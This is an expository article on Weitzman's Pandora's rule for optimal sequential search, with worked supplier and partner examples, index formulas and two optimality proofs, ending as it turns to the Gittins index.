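# Pandora's rule: Weitzman's optimal search index and the choice of partners whose payoffs are uncertain

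## What problem does Pandora's rule solve?

A company will sign one supplier for a part that five firms could make. It can guess roughly how good each firm would be, but to learn a firm's actual value, it has to order samples, send an engineer to the factory and pay a lawyer to read the terms. Checking all five could cost more than it brings in, but signing with the first acceptable firm might mean missing a far better one. So after every check the company has to decide whether to look at another firm, and if so, which.

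Pandora's rule tells a searcher which option to examine next and when to stop. It belongs to search theory, the branch of economics about people and firms who must spend time or money to find someone to deal with. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) described a searcher called Pandora who faces closed boxes, each with an unknown payoff inside, and proved that no strategy does better on average than a simple rule.

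Weitzman's *Optimal search for the best alternative* (1978), an earlier version of his article, was an MIT Energy Laboratory report written under a contract with the US Department of Energy. The same contract produced a sequel, Roberts and Weitzman's *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (1979), with part of the money coming from the laboratory's photovoltaics project. Weitzman's article opens with the example of a research department that has two rival technologies to develop and will use only one.

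### The model

Pandora starts with *n* closed boxes. She does not know the payoff in any of them, but for each box she knows the possible payoffs and the probability of each. The possible payoffs and their probabilities can differ from box to box in any way. The payoffs are independent, so she learns nothing about the other boxes by looking into one.

Each box has an inspection cost, *c*, which can also differ from box to box and which she knows beforehand. She opens boxes one at a time, in any order, and learns each box's exact payoff when she opens it. After each one she can stop or pay to open another, and only the cost limits how many she opens.

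When Pandora stops, she keeps only the largest payoff she has found. She has recall, meaning that she can go back to a box she opened earlier and passed over. Whether recall is realistic depends on the market. Kohn and Shavell (1974), in *The Theory of Search*, observed that a shopper can return to a store if its prices are fixed, while an employer may give a job to someone else if the applicant hesitates. Pandora also has a fallback payoff that she can collect if she opens nothing or if every box she opens disappoints. She cannot take a box without opening it. The rule can fail without this last assumption, called obligatory inspection.

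Weitzman's full version also includes a delay between paying for a box and learning its contents, and an interest rate that makes later payoffs worth less. Later accounts often leave out the delay, including *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) and *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023). The rule has the same form with or without the delay.

Pandora wants to maximize the expected value of the payoff she keeps minus all the inspection costs she has paid. An expected value is an average weighted by probability. A box that pays 14 half the time and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 7, which is about the average payoff she would get from opening many such boxes. This aim makes her risk-neutral, so she values the gamble and a certain 7 equally.

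Economists call the costs she has already paid sunk. She cannot recover them whatever she does next, so they should not affect her choice. The only cost relevant to her decision is that of the next check. If the company has spent a great deal on vetting a firm that turned out to be mediocre, that spending is no reason to sign with the firm or to give up the search.

Pandora also chooses sequentially. After seeing what is in one box, she can decide whether to open another and which one, instead of committing to a list at the start. Much of the value of searching well comes from being able to stop early.

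### Boxes as partners, suppliers and offers

Weitzman interpreted the boxes as jobs, shops and technologies. Beyhaghi and Cai add a company that interviews candidates on site and a student who visits campuses before choosing a university. In *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, Baarslag and Gerding treat each possible deal in a negotiation as a box. Their searcher is a software agent that bargains for a person and can ask how much a given deal would be worth to that person, but each question is a nuisance. Suppliers and bargaining partners can also be treated as boxes.

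| The box | Its payoff | The inspection cost | The fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier | What the contract would be worth to the buyer, less the price | Samples, audits, a factory visit | The present supplier, or making the part in-house |
| A bargaining partner | The value of the deal that talks would lead to | Staff time, fees, travel | No deal |
| A possible offer in a negotiation | Its value to the user, adjusted for the chance that the other side accepts | The bother to the user of answering a question | What the user has if the talks fail |
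| A job | The present value of all its future wages | Effort and strain, less any unemployment benefit or current wages | The job the searcher already has |
| A shop | What the item is worth to the buyer, less the shop's price | The trip, plus going without the item in the meantime | Not buying |
| A new technology | The saving over the current method | Research and development spending | Staying with the current method |

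In the table, the fallback of a worker who searches while employed is the present job, valued over its whole future. For a technology, the fallback is zero, because Weitzman measures the payoff as a saving over the method already in use. Inspection costs can include things that nobody bills for.

The rows for partners and suppliers fit the model least well. In the model, each box's payoff is fixed before the searcher opens it, and opening the box only reveals that payoff. A supplier's production quality is roughly like that. The supplier's price may not be, if the supplier can guess how many rivals the buyer has left to visit and charge accordingly. The model works better when the searcher is learning a fact about the partner than when the partner's terms depend on the search itself.

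### Why the obvious shortcuts fail

A small example from Scully and Terenin, recast here with suppliers, shows that comparing expected values can lead to the wrong choice even when there are few boxes.

Suppose the company has already checked one firm and could sign with it for a gain of 10. It can check two others, a steady firm and a long shot, at a cost of 1 each. The steady firm is worth 14 with probability one half and otherwise nothing. The long shot is worth 18 with probability one fifth and otherwise nothing.

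The company should check another firm before signing, because it has recall: the offer of 10 stays open while it looks elsewhere. A bad result therefore loses it only the 1 it paid for the check. Taken alone, the steady firm has an expected value of 7, or 6 after the inspection cost, and the long shot comes to 2.6 after the same cost. But if the company checks the steady firm and then signs with the better of the two, it gets 14 half the time and 10 the other half, less 1, which averages 11. The same calculation for the long shot gives 10.6, so either check is better than signing immediately for 10.

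The company should check the long shot first, because it can make two more checks. If it could make only one, the steady firm would be the better choice, at 11 against 10.6. With two checks available, starting with the long shot and keeping the steady firm in reserve has an expected value of 11.4. Starting with the steady firm and going on to the long shot only after a bad result has an expected value of 11.3, and committing in advance to check both has an expected value of 11.2. The order matters because of what the company can miss by stopping after one check. If it finds 18 at the long shot, it loses nothing by stopping, because the steady firm could not have been worth more. If it starts with the steady firm and finds 14, it is right to stop, but it never learns whether the long shot would have been worth 18.

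The difference here is only 0.1. Scully and Terenin note that in other cases, looking one step ahead can fall short of the best plan by an arbitrarily large amount.

### Why direct calculation is unwieldy

With two firms left, it is easy to write out the possible plans and compare them. The general method also compares plans, but it works backwards. The first step is to work out, for a single closed box and each possible value of the best payoff so far, whether opening the box beats stopping. The next step is to consider each pair of closed boxes. Opening either one leaves a single closed box, a case already solved, so the best choice for the pair follows. The same reasoning then applies to sets of three, and so on up to the full set.

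This works because Pandora needs to know only which boxes are still closed and the best payoff so far, counting the fallback. With recall, only the largest payoff she has found matters. The payoffs she has seen don't help her predict what is in the closed boxes, because the boxes are independent. She can also ignore what she has already spent, because she can't recover it.

The search problem is hard to compute because each additional box doubles the number of possible sets of closed boxes. Five boxes give 32 sets, ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. For each set, the searcher needs the right decision at every possible level of the best payoff so far. Weitzman called the computation "a combinatoric task of unwieldy proportions" for all but a very small number of boxes. Baarslag and Gerding likewise concluded that in negotiations, even a moderate range of possible deals soon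 makes the backward calculation intractable.

This work would be slow, and it would also produce an enormous table of instructions, with no visible reason why one box comes before another. The best plan might be to open box 7 after a poor result in box 2 but box 4 after a middling one. Beyhaghi and Cai remark that, at first sight, it is not even clear that anyone could write down the best plan in a reasonable amount of space.

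### What economists knew before 1979

Economists had already solved a simpler version of the problem. *Markets with Search Frictions* (2010), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, traces the early models to work by McCall and Mortensen in 1970. In these models, an unemployed worker knows how wages are distributed but not which firm pays what, and samples offers one at a time. The worker does best by accepting the first offer above a reservation wage, the wage at which taking the job and staying unemployed are equally good.

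When all the boxes are identical and the searcher can go back to earlier ones, the rule is a single cutoff, which Weitzman describes as already well known. Suppose every supplier is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, and a check costs 10. If a company already has a supplier worth 80, one more check gives it an even chance of gaining another 20. That gain is worth 10 on average, which equals the cost of the check, so the cutoff is 80. The company should keep checking only while its best supplier so far is worth less than 80.

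The calculation considers only one further check, which is enough when the boxes are identical. If one more check is not worth its cost now, it will not be worth it later either, because the best payoff so far can only rise.

Kohn and Shavell had shown in 1974 that a cutoff of this kind, which they called a switchpoint, exists under much wider conditions. Their searcher may be unsure of the odds, in which case the cutoff moves as she learns about them. Their theorem does not determine which options are most promising, so it does not give an order for trying them. She may plan to try the most promising options first, but they treat that plan as part of her beliefs about what she will draw next.

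A search order was already known for one special problem. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* (1969) concerns a single object hidden in one of several boxes, where a search of the right box may still miss it. If the reward for finding the object is the same in every box, the best strategy at each point is either to stop or to search the box with the highest chance of success per unit of cost. But because there is only one object, each failed search of a box makes the object likelier to be in one of the others. Rival suppliers are a different case because each has its own value.

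### What Weitzman added

Weitzman gave every box its own cutoff, by the same calculation that the identical case had used, and showed that these cutoffs settle the order as well as the stopping point. The cutoff of a box is its index, written *z*: the sure payoff at which Pandora would be indifferent between taking it and inspecting the box. (Weitzman's own term is "reservation price", and other authors write "reservation value" or "Gittins index".)

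Under the rule, if Pandora opens another box, it should be the closed box with the highest index. She should stop once the best payoff she has found, or her fallback if that is better, exceeds the index of every closed box, and then take that payoff.

*Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) gives the rule in nearly the same words and also covers ties. If all the indices are equal, every order is equally good. If the best payoff so far equals the highest remaining index, stopping and continuing are equally good.

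In the supplier example, the long shot has the higher index, so the company checks it first. If the long shot turns out to be worth 18, the company signs with it. If it is worth nothing, the company checks the steady firm, then signs with the better of that firm and the one already offering 10.

Pandora's rule saves work because a box's index depends only on that box's odds and cost, not on the other boxes available. A company with twenty candidates calculates twenty indices and sorts them, without having to consider the million possible sets of closed boxes. It can fix the whole order before the first check, because the results affect only how far down the list it goes. If a twenty-first supplier appears halfway through, the company calculates one more index and adds that supplier to the list, leaving the other twenty indices unchanged.

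## How is the index calculated, and whom does it say to try first?

A company wants one partner for a project and has three candidates. A deal with partner A would be worth 5 or 7 with equal probability, and checking A costs 0.5. A deal with partner B would be worth 12 with probability one quarter and otherwise nothing, and checking B costs 1. A deal with partner C could be worth anything from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, and checking C costs 0.45. If the company signs with nobody, it gets 0.

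| Partner | Payoff | Inspection cost | Expected payoff less cost | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 or 7, equal chances | 0.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| B | 12 with probability 0.25, otherwise 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| C | Anything from 0 to 10 | 0.45 | 4.55 | 7 |

The last two columns rank the partners in opposite orders. A has the highest expected payoff less cost and B the lowest, but Pandora's rule is to try B first.

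### The indifference equation

To find a box's index, imagine that Pandora has only that closed box and a sure payoff of *z*. She can take *z* and stop. Or she can pay *c*, learn the box's payoff *X*, and keep the larger of *X* and *z*. With E standing for expected value, the two choices are equally good when

z = E[max(X, z)] − c.

Subtracting *z* from both sides and moving the cost across gives the usual form:

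c = E[max(0, X − z)].

The right-hand side is the average gain from opening the box when Pandora already has *z*. If the box is worth less than *z*, the gain counts as zero because she keeps *z*. The index is the value of *z* at which the average gain equals the cost of inspecting the box.

For partner B, if *z* = 5, the check has a one-in-four chance of improving on 5 by 7, an average gain of 1.75. That is more than the cost of 1, so 5 is too low. At *z* = 10 the average gain is 0.5, so 10 is too high. At *z* = 8 the average gain equals the cost, so B's index is 8.

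This comparison covers only opening one box and then stopping, although the company may actually go on to other partners. Weitzman thought it remarkable that such a short-sighted calculation is enough, and this has to be proved.

Every box with a positive inspection cost has exactly one index. When *z* is very low, the average gain from opening the box is greater than *c*. As *z* rises, the gain falls continuously until it reaches zero at the box's highest possible payoff, so it equals *c* at exactly one value of *z*.

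This also makes the index easy to find by computer when no formula exists. Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index*, use bisection. They start with a range that must contain the index, test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the index, and repeat. Ten rounds shrink the range about a thousandfold. They also show that if the inspection cost is uncertain, the searcher can use its average in the equation. Weitzman had said the same for costs that vary independently of everything else.

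### When the answer takes time

Weitzman's full version, with its delay and interest rate, needs one more number: a discount factor, β, the present value of 1 received when the result arrives. At an interest rate of 10 per cent per period, β is 1/1.1, or about 0.909, for a one-period check. Pandora can take the sure payoff now at its full value, but if she opens the box she collects only after the delay. She is indifferent when z = βE[max(X, z)] − c, which rearranges to

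c = βE[max(0, X − z)] − (1 − β)z.

The last term is the loss from waiting, because she goes without *z* in the meantime. If β = 1, the term vanishes and the equation reduces to the simpler one. If β < 1, the solution is still unique, because the right-hand side falls continuously from plus infinity to minus infinity as *z* rises, so it equals *c* exactly once, even if inspection is free.

Suppose that checking partner B takes one period, with a discount rate of 10 per cent per period, while the company can check A and C immediately. B's index drops from 8 to about 5.4, and B goes from first place to last.

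Weitzman also suggested reading 1 − β as the probability that inspecting the box causes an accident that wipes out every payoff and ends the search. He used this reading to recover an old result about a mining machine that may break down at each mine it works. The owner should send it next to the mine with the most gold per unit of breakdown risk.

Chen and Urgun (2026), in *Schedules and Prioritization*, derive the same equation from the problem of a person dividing her time among several responsibilities. A box is then a task whose uncertainty disappears after one step. Its index reflects how valuable her time would have to be before she put the task off.

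### Formulas for common cases

Suppose a box pays *R* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. Only the good outcome can beat *z*, so the equation becomes p(R − z) = c, and

z = R − c/p.

Partner B's index is therefore 12 − 1/0.25 = 8. The formula also gives partner A's index, 7 − 0.5/0.5 = 6, because A's worse payoff of 5 is below the index and so adds nothing to the gain. The formula fails when the cost is high enough to push the result below the box's worse payoff. Pandora would then keep the contents of the box whatever she found, so the index is the expected payoff minus the cost.

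Boxes with a single possible prize keep the algebra short in harder problems. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) uses them to study a searcher who does not know the odds and wants to limit her worst possible regret.

If the payoff is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *H*, the chance of beating *z* is (H − z)/H, and the average margin when it does so is (H − z)/2. Multiplying the two gives c = (H − z)²/2H, so

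z = H − √(2Hc).

For partner C, the index is 10 − √9 = 7. Armstrong's *Ordered Consumer Search* (2016) uses the same formula with *H* = 1 for shoppers who must visit a seller to learn how much they like its product.

Studies of real shoppers usually assume a bell curve. Ursu, Seiler and Honka (2023), in *The Sequential Search Model*, give the index for a payoff with mean μ and standard deviation σ as z = μ + σm. The number *m* depends only on the ratio of the cost to the standard deviation, and solves

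c/σ = φ(m) − m(1 − Φ(m)),

where φ(m) is the height of the standard bell curve at *m* and Φ(m) is the share of the curve lying below *m*. A box with mean 5, standard deviation 2 and cost 0.2 has *m* of about 0.9 and an index of about 6.8. When the cost is about 0.4 standard deviations, *m* is zero and the index equals the mean. For costlier inspections the index is below the mean.

Weitzman also interprets the index as the expected value of the best search through an endless supply of identical boxes, after paying for all the inspections. With endless copies of partner B, the company would need four checks on average to find a 12, at a cost of 1 each, which leaves 8. With endless copies of A, it would need two checks on average to find a 7, at 0.5 each, which leaves 6. With endless copies of C, it would keep checking until it found a payoff above 7. Three copies in ten have such a payoff,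 averaging 8.5, and finding one would cost 1.5 on average, which leaves 7.

### Following every branch

Based on the indices, the company should check B first, then C, then A. With only three partners, we can calculate what starting with each one is worth if the company searches optimally from there.

If the company starts with B, it pays 1 for the check, and with probability 0.25 it finds a payoff of 12 and signs. Otherwise it has nothing and pays 0.45 to check C. With probability 0.4, C is worth more than 6, which is A's index, so the company signs with C for an average of 8. If C is worth less than 6, the company checks A and takes the better of the two, for an average of 5.54 after the cost of checking A. The expected value after a failure at B is therefore 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5.54 − 0.45, or 6.075, and the whole plan is worth 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 6.075 − 1 = 6.556.

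If the company starts with C, it stops when C is worth more than 8, which happens one time in five and brings 9 on average. When C is worth between 6 and 8, the company checks B and takes C if B fails, for an average of 7.25 after paying for B. When C is worth less than 6, the company checks B and then, if necessary, A, for an average of 6.156. Weighting the three cases by their probabilities and subtracting the 0.45 cost of checking C gives 6.494.

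Starting with A is worse still. Both of A's possible payoffs, 5 and 7, are below B's index of 8, so the company always goes on to check B. If A is worth 7, the company averages 7.25, and checking C after B fails would not raise this average. If A is worth 5, the company does check C after B fails, and it averages 6.35. The mean of the two averages is 6.8, and subtracting 0.5 for checking A leaves 6.300.

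| Start with | Chance that the search ends after one check | Value of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| B | 25% | 6.556 |
| C | 20% | 6.494 |
| A | 0% | 6.300 |

The company does worse by starting with A because it then has to pay to check B too, whatever it finds at A. If it starts with B, it often avoids paying for A.

The company should start with B only if it can check as many partners as it likes. If it could check only one, it should choose A, which is worth 5.5, against 4.55 for C and 2 for B. If it could check at most two, it should start with C, which gives 6.167, against 6.125 for starting with B and 6.025 for starting with A. Starting with C works well because the company can then choose its second partner based on what C is worth. It should check the dependable A if C is worth less than about 4.7, and the long shot B if C is worth between that and 8. Weitzman warned that his rule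 does not settle the order when the searcher may open only some of the boxes.

### Alpha and omega

In Weitzman's own example, a research department has two rival technologies, one of which looks better on every usual measure. The alpha process would save 100 or 55 with equal probability, costs 15 to develop and takes one period. The omega process would save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, costs 20 to develop and takes two periods. The interest rate is 10 per cent per period.

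Alpha is cheaper and quicker to develop than omega, and less risky. Its expected saving is 77.5, against 48 for omega, and its worst case is better. If the department could develop only one of them, alpha would be worth 55.5 and omega 19.7. Weitzman guessed that most economists and engineers would start with alpha.

The indices come from the equation with delay. Alpha's β is 1/1.1 and omega's is 1/1.21, so

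15 = 0.909 × 0.5 × (100 − z) − 0.091z, which gives z ≈ 55.8 for alpha, and

20 = 0.826 × 0.2 × (240 − z) − 0.174z, which gives z ≈ 58.0 for omega.

The department develops omega first. If omega succeeds, the department never pays for alpha, and if omega fails, it develops alpha. This plan is worth 56.3. If the department started with alpha, it would stop if the saving were 100 and go on to omega if the saving were 55, since going on would then be worth 56.0. That plan is worth 55.9.

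The gain from the right order is only 0.4. If omega cost 21 to develop instead of 20, its index would be about 55.1 and alpha would go first. In a case like this, an error of a few per cent in an estimate can change the order, but the loss from choosing the wrong order is then small.

Omega's lead is much clearer when results are instant. For that version of the example, Beyhaghi and Cai find indices of 70 for alpha and 140 for omega. The best plan, which starts with omega, is worth 78, while starting with alpha is worth 75. A department that started with alpha would always pay for both projects, because even a saving of 100 from alpha is below omega's index of 140. Starting with omega saves alpha's cost of 15 one time in five, which accounts for the difference of 3.

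### What moves the index

A higher inspection cost lowers the index, especially for options that are unlikely to succeed, because the formula z = R − c/p divides the cost by the chance of success. Adding 0.1 to the cost of a check lowers A's index by 0.2 and B's by 0.4. If all three checks cost twice as much, the indices become 5.8 for C, 5 for A and 4 for B, so B drops from first place to last. Xie and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which risky options rank higher when inspection costs are low and safer ones rank higher when they are high.

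Xie and colleagues study Bayesian optimization, a method for finding the best setting of a system, such as a machine-learning program, when each trial is costly. The most popular way to account for costs is to divide the expected improvement by the cost of the trial. For the three partners, that ratio is 12 for A, 11.1 for C and 3 for B, which is the wrong order from top to bottom. Doubling every cost would halve each ratio and leave the ranking unchanged, so the ratio does not reflect that long shots are more worth trying when search costs are low. Xie and colleagues note that this method can do arbitrarily worse than the best plan, because the searcher spends too much on low-cost options of little value.

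A longer delay and a higher interest rate also lower the index. They lower a high index more, because the loss from waiting, (1 − β)*z*, grows with *z*. In Weitzman's example, delay lowers the index of alpha from 70 to 55.8 and that of omega, which has a longer wait, from 140 to 58.0.

A wider spread of payoffs at the top raises the index. If partner B paid 24 with probability one eighth instead of 12 with probability one quarter, the expected payoff would still be 3, but the index would double to 24 − 8 = 16. In the bell-curve case, doubling the standard deviation from 2 to 4, with the mean still 5 and the cost still 0.2, raises the index from about 6.8 to about 10.

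Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016), in *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search*, explain the index with a call option, which is the right to buy something later at a fixed price, called the strike price. Imagine that Pandora pays for an inspection by selling an investor the right to any value in the box above the strike price. The index is the strike price at which the fair value of that right exactly covers the inspection cost. The investor gains from high payoffs and loses nothing more when the payoff is very low, so the right is worth more when the top payoffs are more spread out. Pandora can then set a higher strike price and still cover the inspection cost, so the index is higher.

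The index also depends on how much the inspection reveals. So far, checking partner B has settled whether the deal is worth 12 or nothing. If a check gives only a hint, the payoff in the equation is the deal's expected value after the hint. Suppose B passes the check half the time and, having passed, is worth 12 with probability one half. The company would then value B at 6 or at 0, and the index would be 6 − 1/0.5 = 4. *Feasible Search Behavior* gives the limits for boxes with two possible payoffs. A check that reveals nothing gives an index equal to the expected payoff minus the cost, which is 2 for partner B. A check that reveals everything gives 8, and partly revealing checks can give any index in between. A cheap check that reveals little can therefore put a partner with a small chance of a large payoff last in the order.

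Changing a partner's payoffs below the index does not affect the index, as long as they stay below it. Partner A's index would still be 6 if its worse payoff were 0 instead of 5, although its expected payoff would fall from 6 to 3.5. The company would check the partners in the same order, but the value of the whole plan would fall from 6.556 to 6.088 because A would be a worse partner to end up with.

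### Why the order differs from worth

A company would lose most by removing A from its list of candidates. Without A, the best search is worth 5.413, a loss of 1.14. Without B it is worth 6.075, and without C 6.125, so removing either one lowers the value by less than 0.5. In Weitzman's example, the value of the best plan falls from 56.3 to 19.7 without alpha, but only to 55.5 without omega.

A is also the partner the company is most likely to sign with. Under Pandora's rule it signs with A in 41 per cent of searches, with C in 34 per cent and with B in 25 per cent. It checks A last, and in more than half of searches it never checks A.

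Weitzman explains that Pandora can open any box later, so the only reason to open one now is the chance that it will end the search. Partner A is unlikely to end the search while B and C are still closed. Its value is as a good fallback if the others fail, and the company keeps that fallback without paying to check A in advance. B has a one-in-four chance of making every other check unnecessary, and that chance is worth most before the company has paid for the other checks.

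## Why is the rule optimal?

The chance of ending the search early is a good reason to check partner B first, but proving that Pandora's rule is optimal requires showing that no other plan does better on average. That includes plans much more complicated than a fixed order, such as checking C first and then deciding whether to check A or B next depending on what C is worth.

Weitzman proved that the rule is optimal by showing that Pandora always gains by moving the box with the highest index to the front. Kleinberg and colleagues later found a shorter proof that uses an accounting argument. Both proofs start from the equation that defines the index, c = E[max(0, X − z)]. This section presents them for searches without delay.

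### Weitzman's proof: moving the best box forward

Weitzman proved by induction that the rule is optimal for any number of closed boxes. He showed that it is optimal when one box is closed, and that if it is optimal for some number of closed boxes, it is also optimal for one more.

Suppose only one box is still closed and Pandora's best payoff so far, counting the fallback, is *y*. The average gain from opening the box exceeds the cost only when *y* is below the box's index, so she should open the box in that case and stop otherwise, as the rule prescribes.

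Now suppose the rule is optimal whenever *m* boxes are closed, whatever the value of *y*, and consider *m* + 1 closed boxes. Let T be the box with the highest index, z_T.

If *y* is at least z_T, Pandora should stop. If she opened any other box, her best payoff would still be at least as high as every remaining index, so she should stop after that one. But opening a single box is not worth the cost when *y* is already at least as high as the box's index.

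If *y* is below z_T, she should open something, because opening T and then stopping is better than stopping now. It remains to show that she should open T and not some box L with a lower index.

Suppose she opens L first. This leaves only *m* boxes closed, so the rule gives the best way to continue. T has the highest index among them, so she opens it next unless L's payoff is at least z_T. Compare this with a plan that opens T first, stops if T's payoff is at least z_T, and otherwise opens L and continues as the L-first plan would.

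| T's payoff is at least z_T | L's payoff is at least z_T | Opening L first | Opening T first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Pays for both and continues | Pays for both and continues |
| No | Yes | Pays for L, takes L | Pays for both, takes L |
| Yes | No | Pays for both, takes T | Pays for T, takes T |
| Yes | Yes | Pays for L, takes L | Pays for T, takes T |

Let *p* be the chance that T's payoff is at least z_T, and *q* the same chance for L. Write w_T and w_L for the average payoffs of T and L when they reach that level. Adding up the last three rows, each weighted by its probability, the advantage of opening T first is

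p·c_L − q·c_T + pq(w_T − w_L).

T's index equation can be written c_T = p(w_T − z_T), because only payoffs above z_T add to the gain. Substituting this for c_T leaves

p·(c_L − q(w_L − z_T)) = p·(c_L − E[max(0, X_L − z_T)]).

The bracket is the cost of inspecting L minus the average gain from doing so when Pandora already has z_T. The gain would equal the cost if she had a payoff equal to L's index. Since z_T is higher than that index, the gain is smaller than the cost and the bracket is positive. The chance *p* is also positive, because inspecting T has a positive cost and its payoff must therefore sometimes exceed its index, z_T. So opening T first is strictly better.

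The T-first plan may still differ from Pandora's rule, because if T disappoints it opens L next, even if another closed box has a higher index. But once T is open, only *m* boxes remain closed, and the rule is optimal for *m* boxes by the induction hypothesis. Switching to the rule then cannot make the plan worse, which completes the induction.

The three-partner example shows both steps. Starting with partner A is worth 6.300. A's payoff never exceeds B's index of 8, so the bracket equals A's inspection cost of 0.5. B succeeds one time in four, so moving B to the front adds 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and raises the plan's value to 6.425. If B fails, the company still checks A before C, and reversing that order raises the value to 6.556. If the company starts with C instead, the plan is worth 6.494, and moving B to the front adds 0.25 × (0.45 − 0.2) = 0.0625, which raises the value to 6.556 in one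 step.

Weitzman's own calculation is longer because it allows for delay and because his comparison plan stops as soon as T's payoff reaches the second-highest index. He wrote the difference between the plans as a sum of five terms, none of them negative, and concluded that the total is strictly positive. A plan that opens a lower-index box first therefore cannot be optimal.

### The accounting proof

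Kleinberg and colleagues' proof uses the capped value of a box, which is the smaller of its payoff and its index, min(X, z).

| Partner | Payoff | Index | Capped value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 or 7 | 6 | 5 or 6 |
| B | 12 or 0 | 8 | 8 or 0 |
| C | Anything from 0 to 10 | 7 | The payoff if it is below 7, otherwise 7 |

An investor who pays to inspect a box in return for any value above its index breaks even on average, provided Pandora always takes the box when its payoff turns out to be above the index. Pandora pays nothing for inspections and keeps the capped value of the box she takes. But if she finds a payoff above the index and doesn't take that box, the investor has paid for the inspection and receives nothing. Without an investor, Pandora bears that loss herself.

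For any plan and any one box, let *I* be 1 if the plan inspects the box and 0 otherwise, and let *A* be 1 if the plan takes the box and 0 otherwise. The box's net payoff is then A·X − I·c.

By the index equation, *c* is the average of max(0, X − z). Pandora decides whether to inspect the box before she sees its payoff, and the other boxes tell her nothing about it. So on average the cost she pays, I·c, equals I·max(0, X − z), and

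E[A·X − I·c] = E[A·X − I·max(0, X − z)].

She can take only a box that she has inspected, so *A* is never larger than *I*. Replacing *I* with *A* therefore subtracts the same amount or less:

E[A·X − I·c] ≤ E[A·(X − max(0, X − z))] = E[A·min(X, z)].

So a plan's average net payoff from a box is at most the average capped value it collects there. The two are equal unless the plan sometimes inspects the box, finds a payoff above the index and then doesn't take it.

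The fallback works like a box that is already open, so its capped value is the fallback itself. Because Pandora takes only one payoff, adding up all the boxes shows that no plan can be worth more on average than the average of the highest capped value, counting the fallback.

Pandora's rule reaches this limit. First, Pandora never turns down a payoff above its box's index. She opens boxes in descending order of index, so such a payoff is also above every remaining index, and she stops. She takes that payoff because it is her best. If an earlier one had been above this box's index, she would have stopped before opening the box.

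Second, she always ends up with the highest capped value. Suppose she takes a payoff *X* from a box with index *z*. No other capped value can be higher than the smaller of *X* and *z*:

- The boxes still closed have indices no higher than *z*, because of the order, and no higher than *X*, because she stopped. Their capped values cannot be higher than their indices.
- The fallback and the boxes she opened earlier paid no more than *z*, or she would have stopped before opening this box. They also paid no more than *X*, because she takes the best payoff.
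- If she opened other boxes later, *X* was below *z*, so the capped value of this box is *X*. The later boxes paid no more than that.

If she takes the fallback, it is at least as high as every payoff she has found and every index left, so it is also the highest capped value. The expected payoff of the best plan, after all inspection costs, is therefore

E[max(fallback, min(X₁, z₁), …, min(Xₙ, zₙ))].

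### Using the formula

In the three-partner example, the fallback is zero. One time in four, B's capped value is 8, which is higher than A's or C's can be. The rest of the time, the highest capped value is A's or C's. If A's is 6, the higher of the two is 6.35 on average, and if A's is 5, it is 5.8 on average. The mean of these is 6.075, so the formula gives 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 6.075 = 6.556, the same result as following every branch.

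The company always signs with the partner whose capped value is highest, so the capped values also determine how often it signs with each partner.

If the company already has a partner worth 6.5, A no longer affects the result, because its capped value is never above 6. The formula gives 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 6.6625, or about 7.0, so the search is worth only about 0.5 more than keeping the present partner.

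Beyhaghi and Cai test the formula on Weitzman's two technologies, leaving out the delay. Alpha's capped value is 55 or 70 and omega's is 0 or 140, so the best plan is worth 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78, which matches the direct calculation.

The formula is quick to use even with many boxes, because the chance that every capped value is below a given level is the product of the separate chances for each box. With twenty suppliers, the company multiplies twenty numbers at each level.

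The same accounting shows why starting with A loses 0.256 on average compared with the rule. First, if A is worth 7, which is above its index, the company still checks B, and it leaves A if B is worth 12. It leaves A this way in one search in eight and loses 1 each time, for an average loss of 0.125 per search. Second, if A is worth 7 and B fails, the company signs with A, whose capped value is 6, although C's capped value could be as high as 7. This happens in three searches in eight and loses 0.35 on average, which adds 0.131.

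### What each proof adds

Weitzman's proof covers boxes whose results take time to arrive, and the delay can differ from box to box. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their account applies only when inspection is instant. Weitzman's proof also shows directly why a wrong order can be improved. But it does not give the value of the best plan, which Pandora would still have to find by following the branches of the decision tree.

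The accounting proof gives that value. It also sets an upper limit on what any plan can achieve, without working out the best continuation. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote the proof for several bidders who must each pay to learn what an item is worth to them. Their limit holds even for a central planner who can order the bidders to inspect.

The accounting proof also makes it easy to see what each assumption of the model does:

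- Independence allows the proof to replace the inspection cost with the average value above the index. If other boxes gave hints about this one, Pandora could inspect it mainly when it was likely to be good.
- Obligatory inspection ensures that *A* is never larger than *I*.
- Recall lets her take the best payoff she has found, even if she found it several boxes ago.

The same idea works in some wider problems. *The Markovian Price of Information* (Gupta, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studies an oil company that inspects drilling sites in stages and may choose several of them. A site's capped value becomes the lowest index it has had at any stage, and no strategy can get more than that from the site. Scully and Terenin add that such a limit can hold even when no index rule is optimal, and that researchers use it to prove that simpler rules come close to the best plan.

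Several economists arrived at the capped value in different ways. Beyhaghi and Cai, who call it the deferred value, trace an early form to Armstrong and Vickers in 2015. They credit Armstrong, and also Choi and colleagues, with discovering it independently. Kleinberg and colleagues point to an older proof by the mathematician Richard Weber for a different problem.

### The Gittins index

That problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines, or arms, and pulls one in each period. Each pull pays a reward and may change what she knows about that arm, while the other arms stay as they were. Each period of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor β, which is less than 1. She wants the highest discounted total, so she has to weigh the arm that looks best now against arms she knows less about.

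Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* gives the example of a doctor choosing between two drugs, with a discount factor of β = 0.9. The first drug has worked for two of five patients and the second for six of thirteen. If the doctor knew nothing about either drug beforehand, the estimated chances of success are 43 and 47 per cent. The doctor should still give the next patient the first drug, because there is more left to learn about it and a good result would benefit later patients too.

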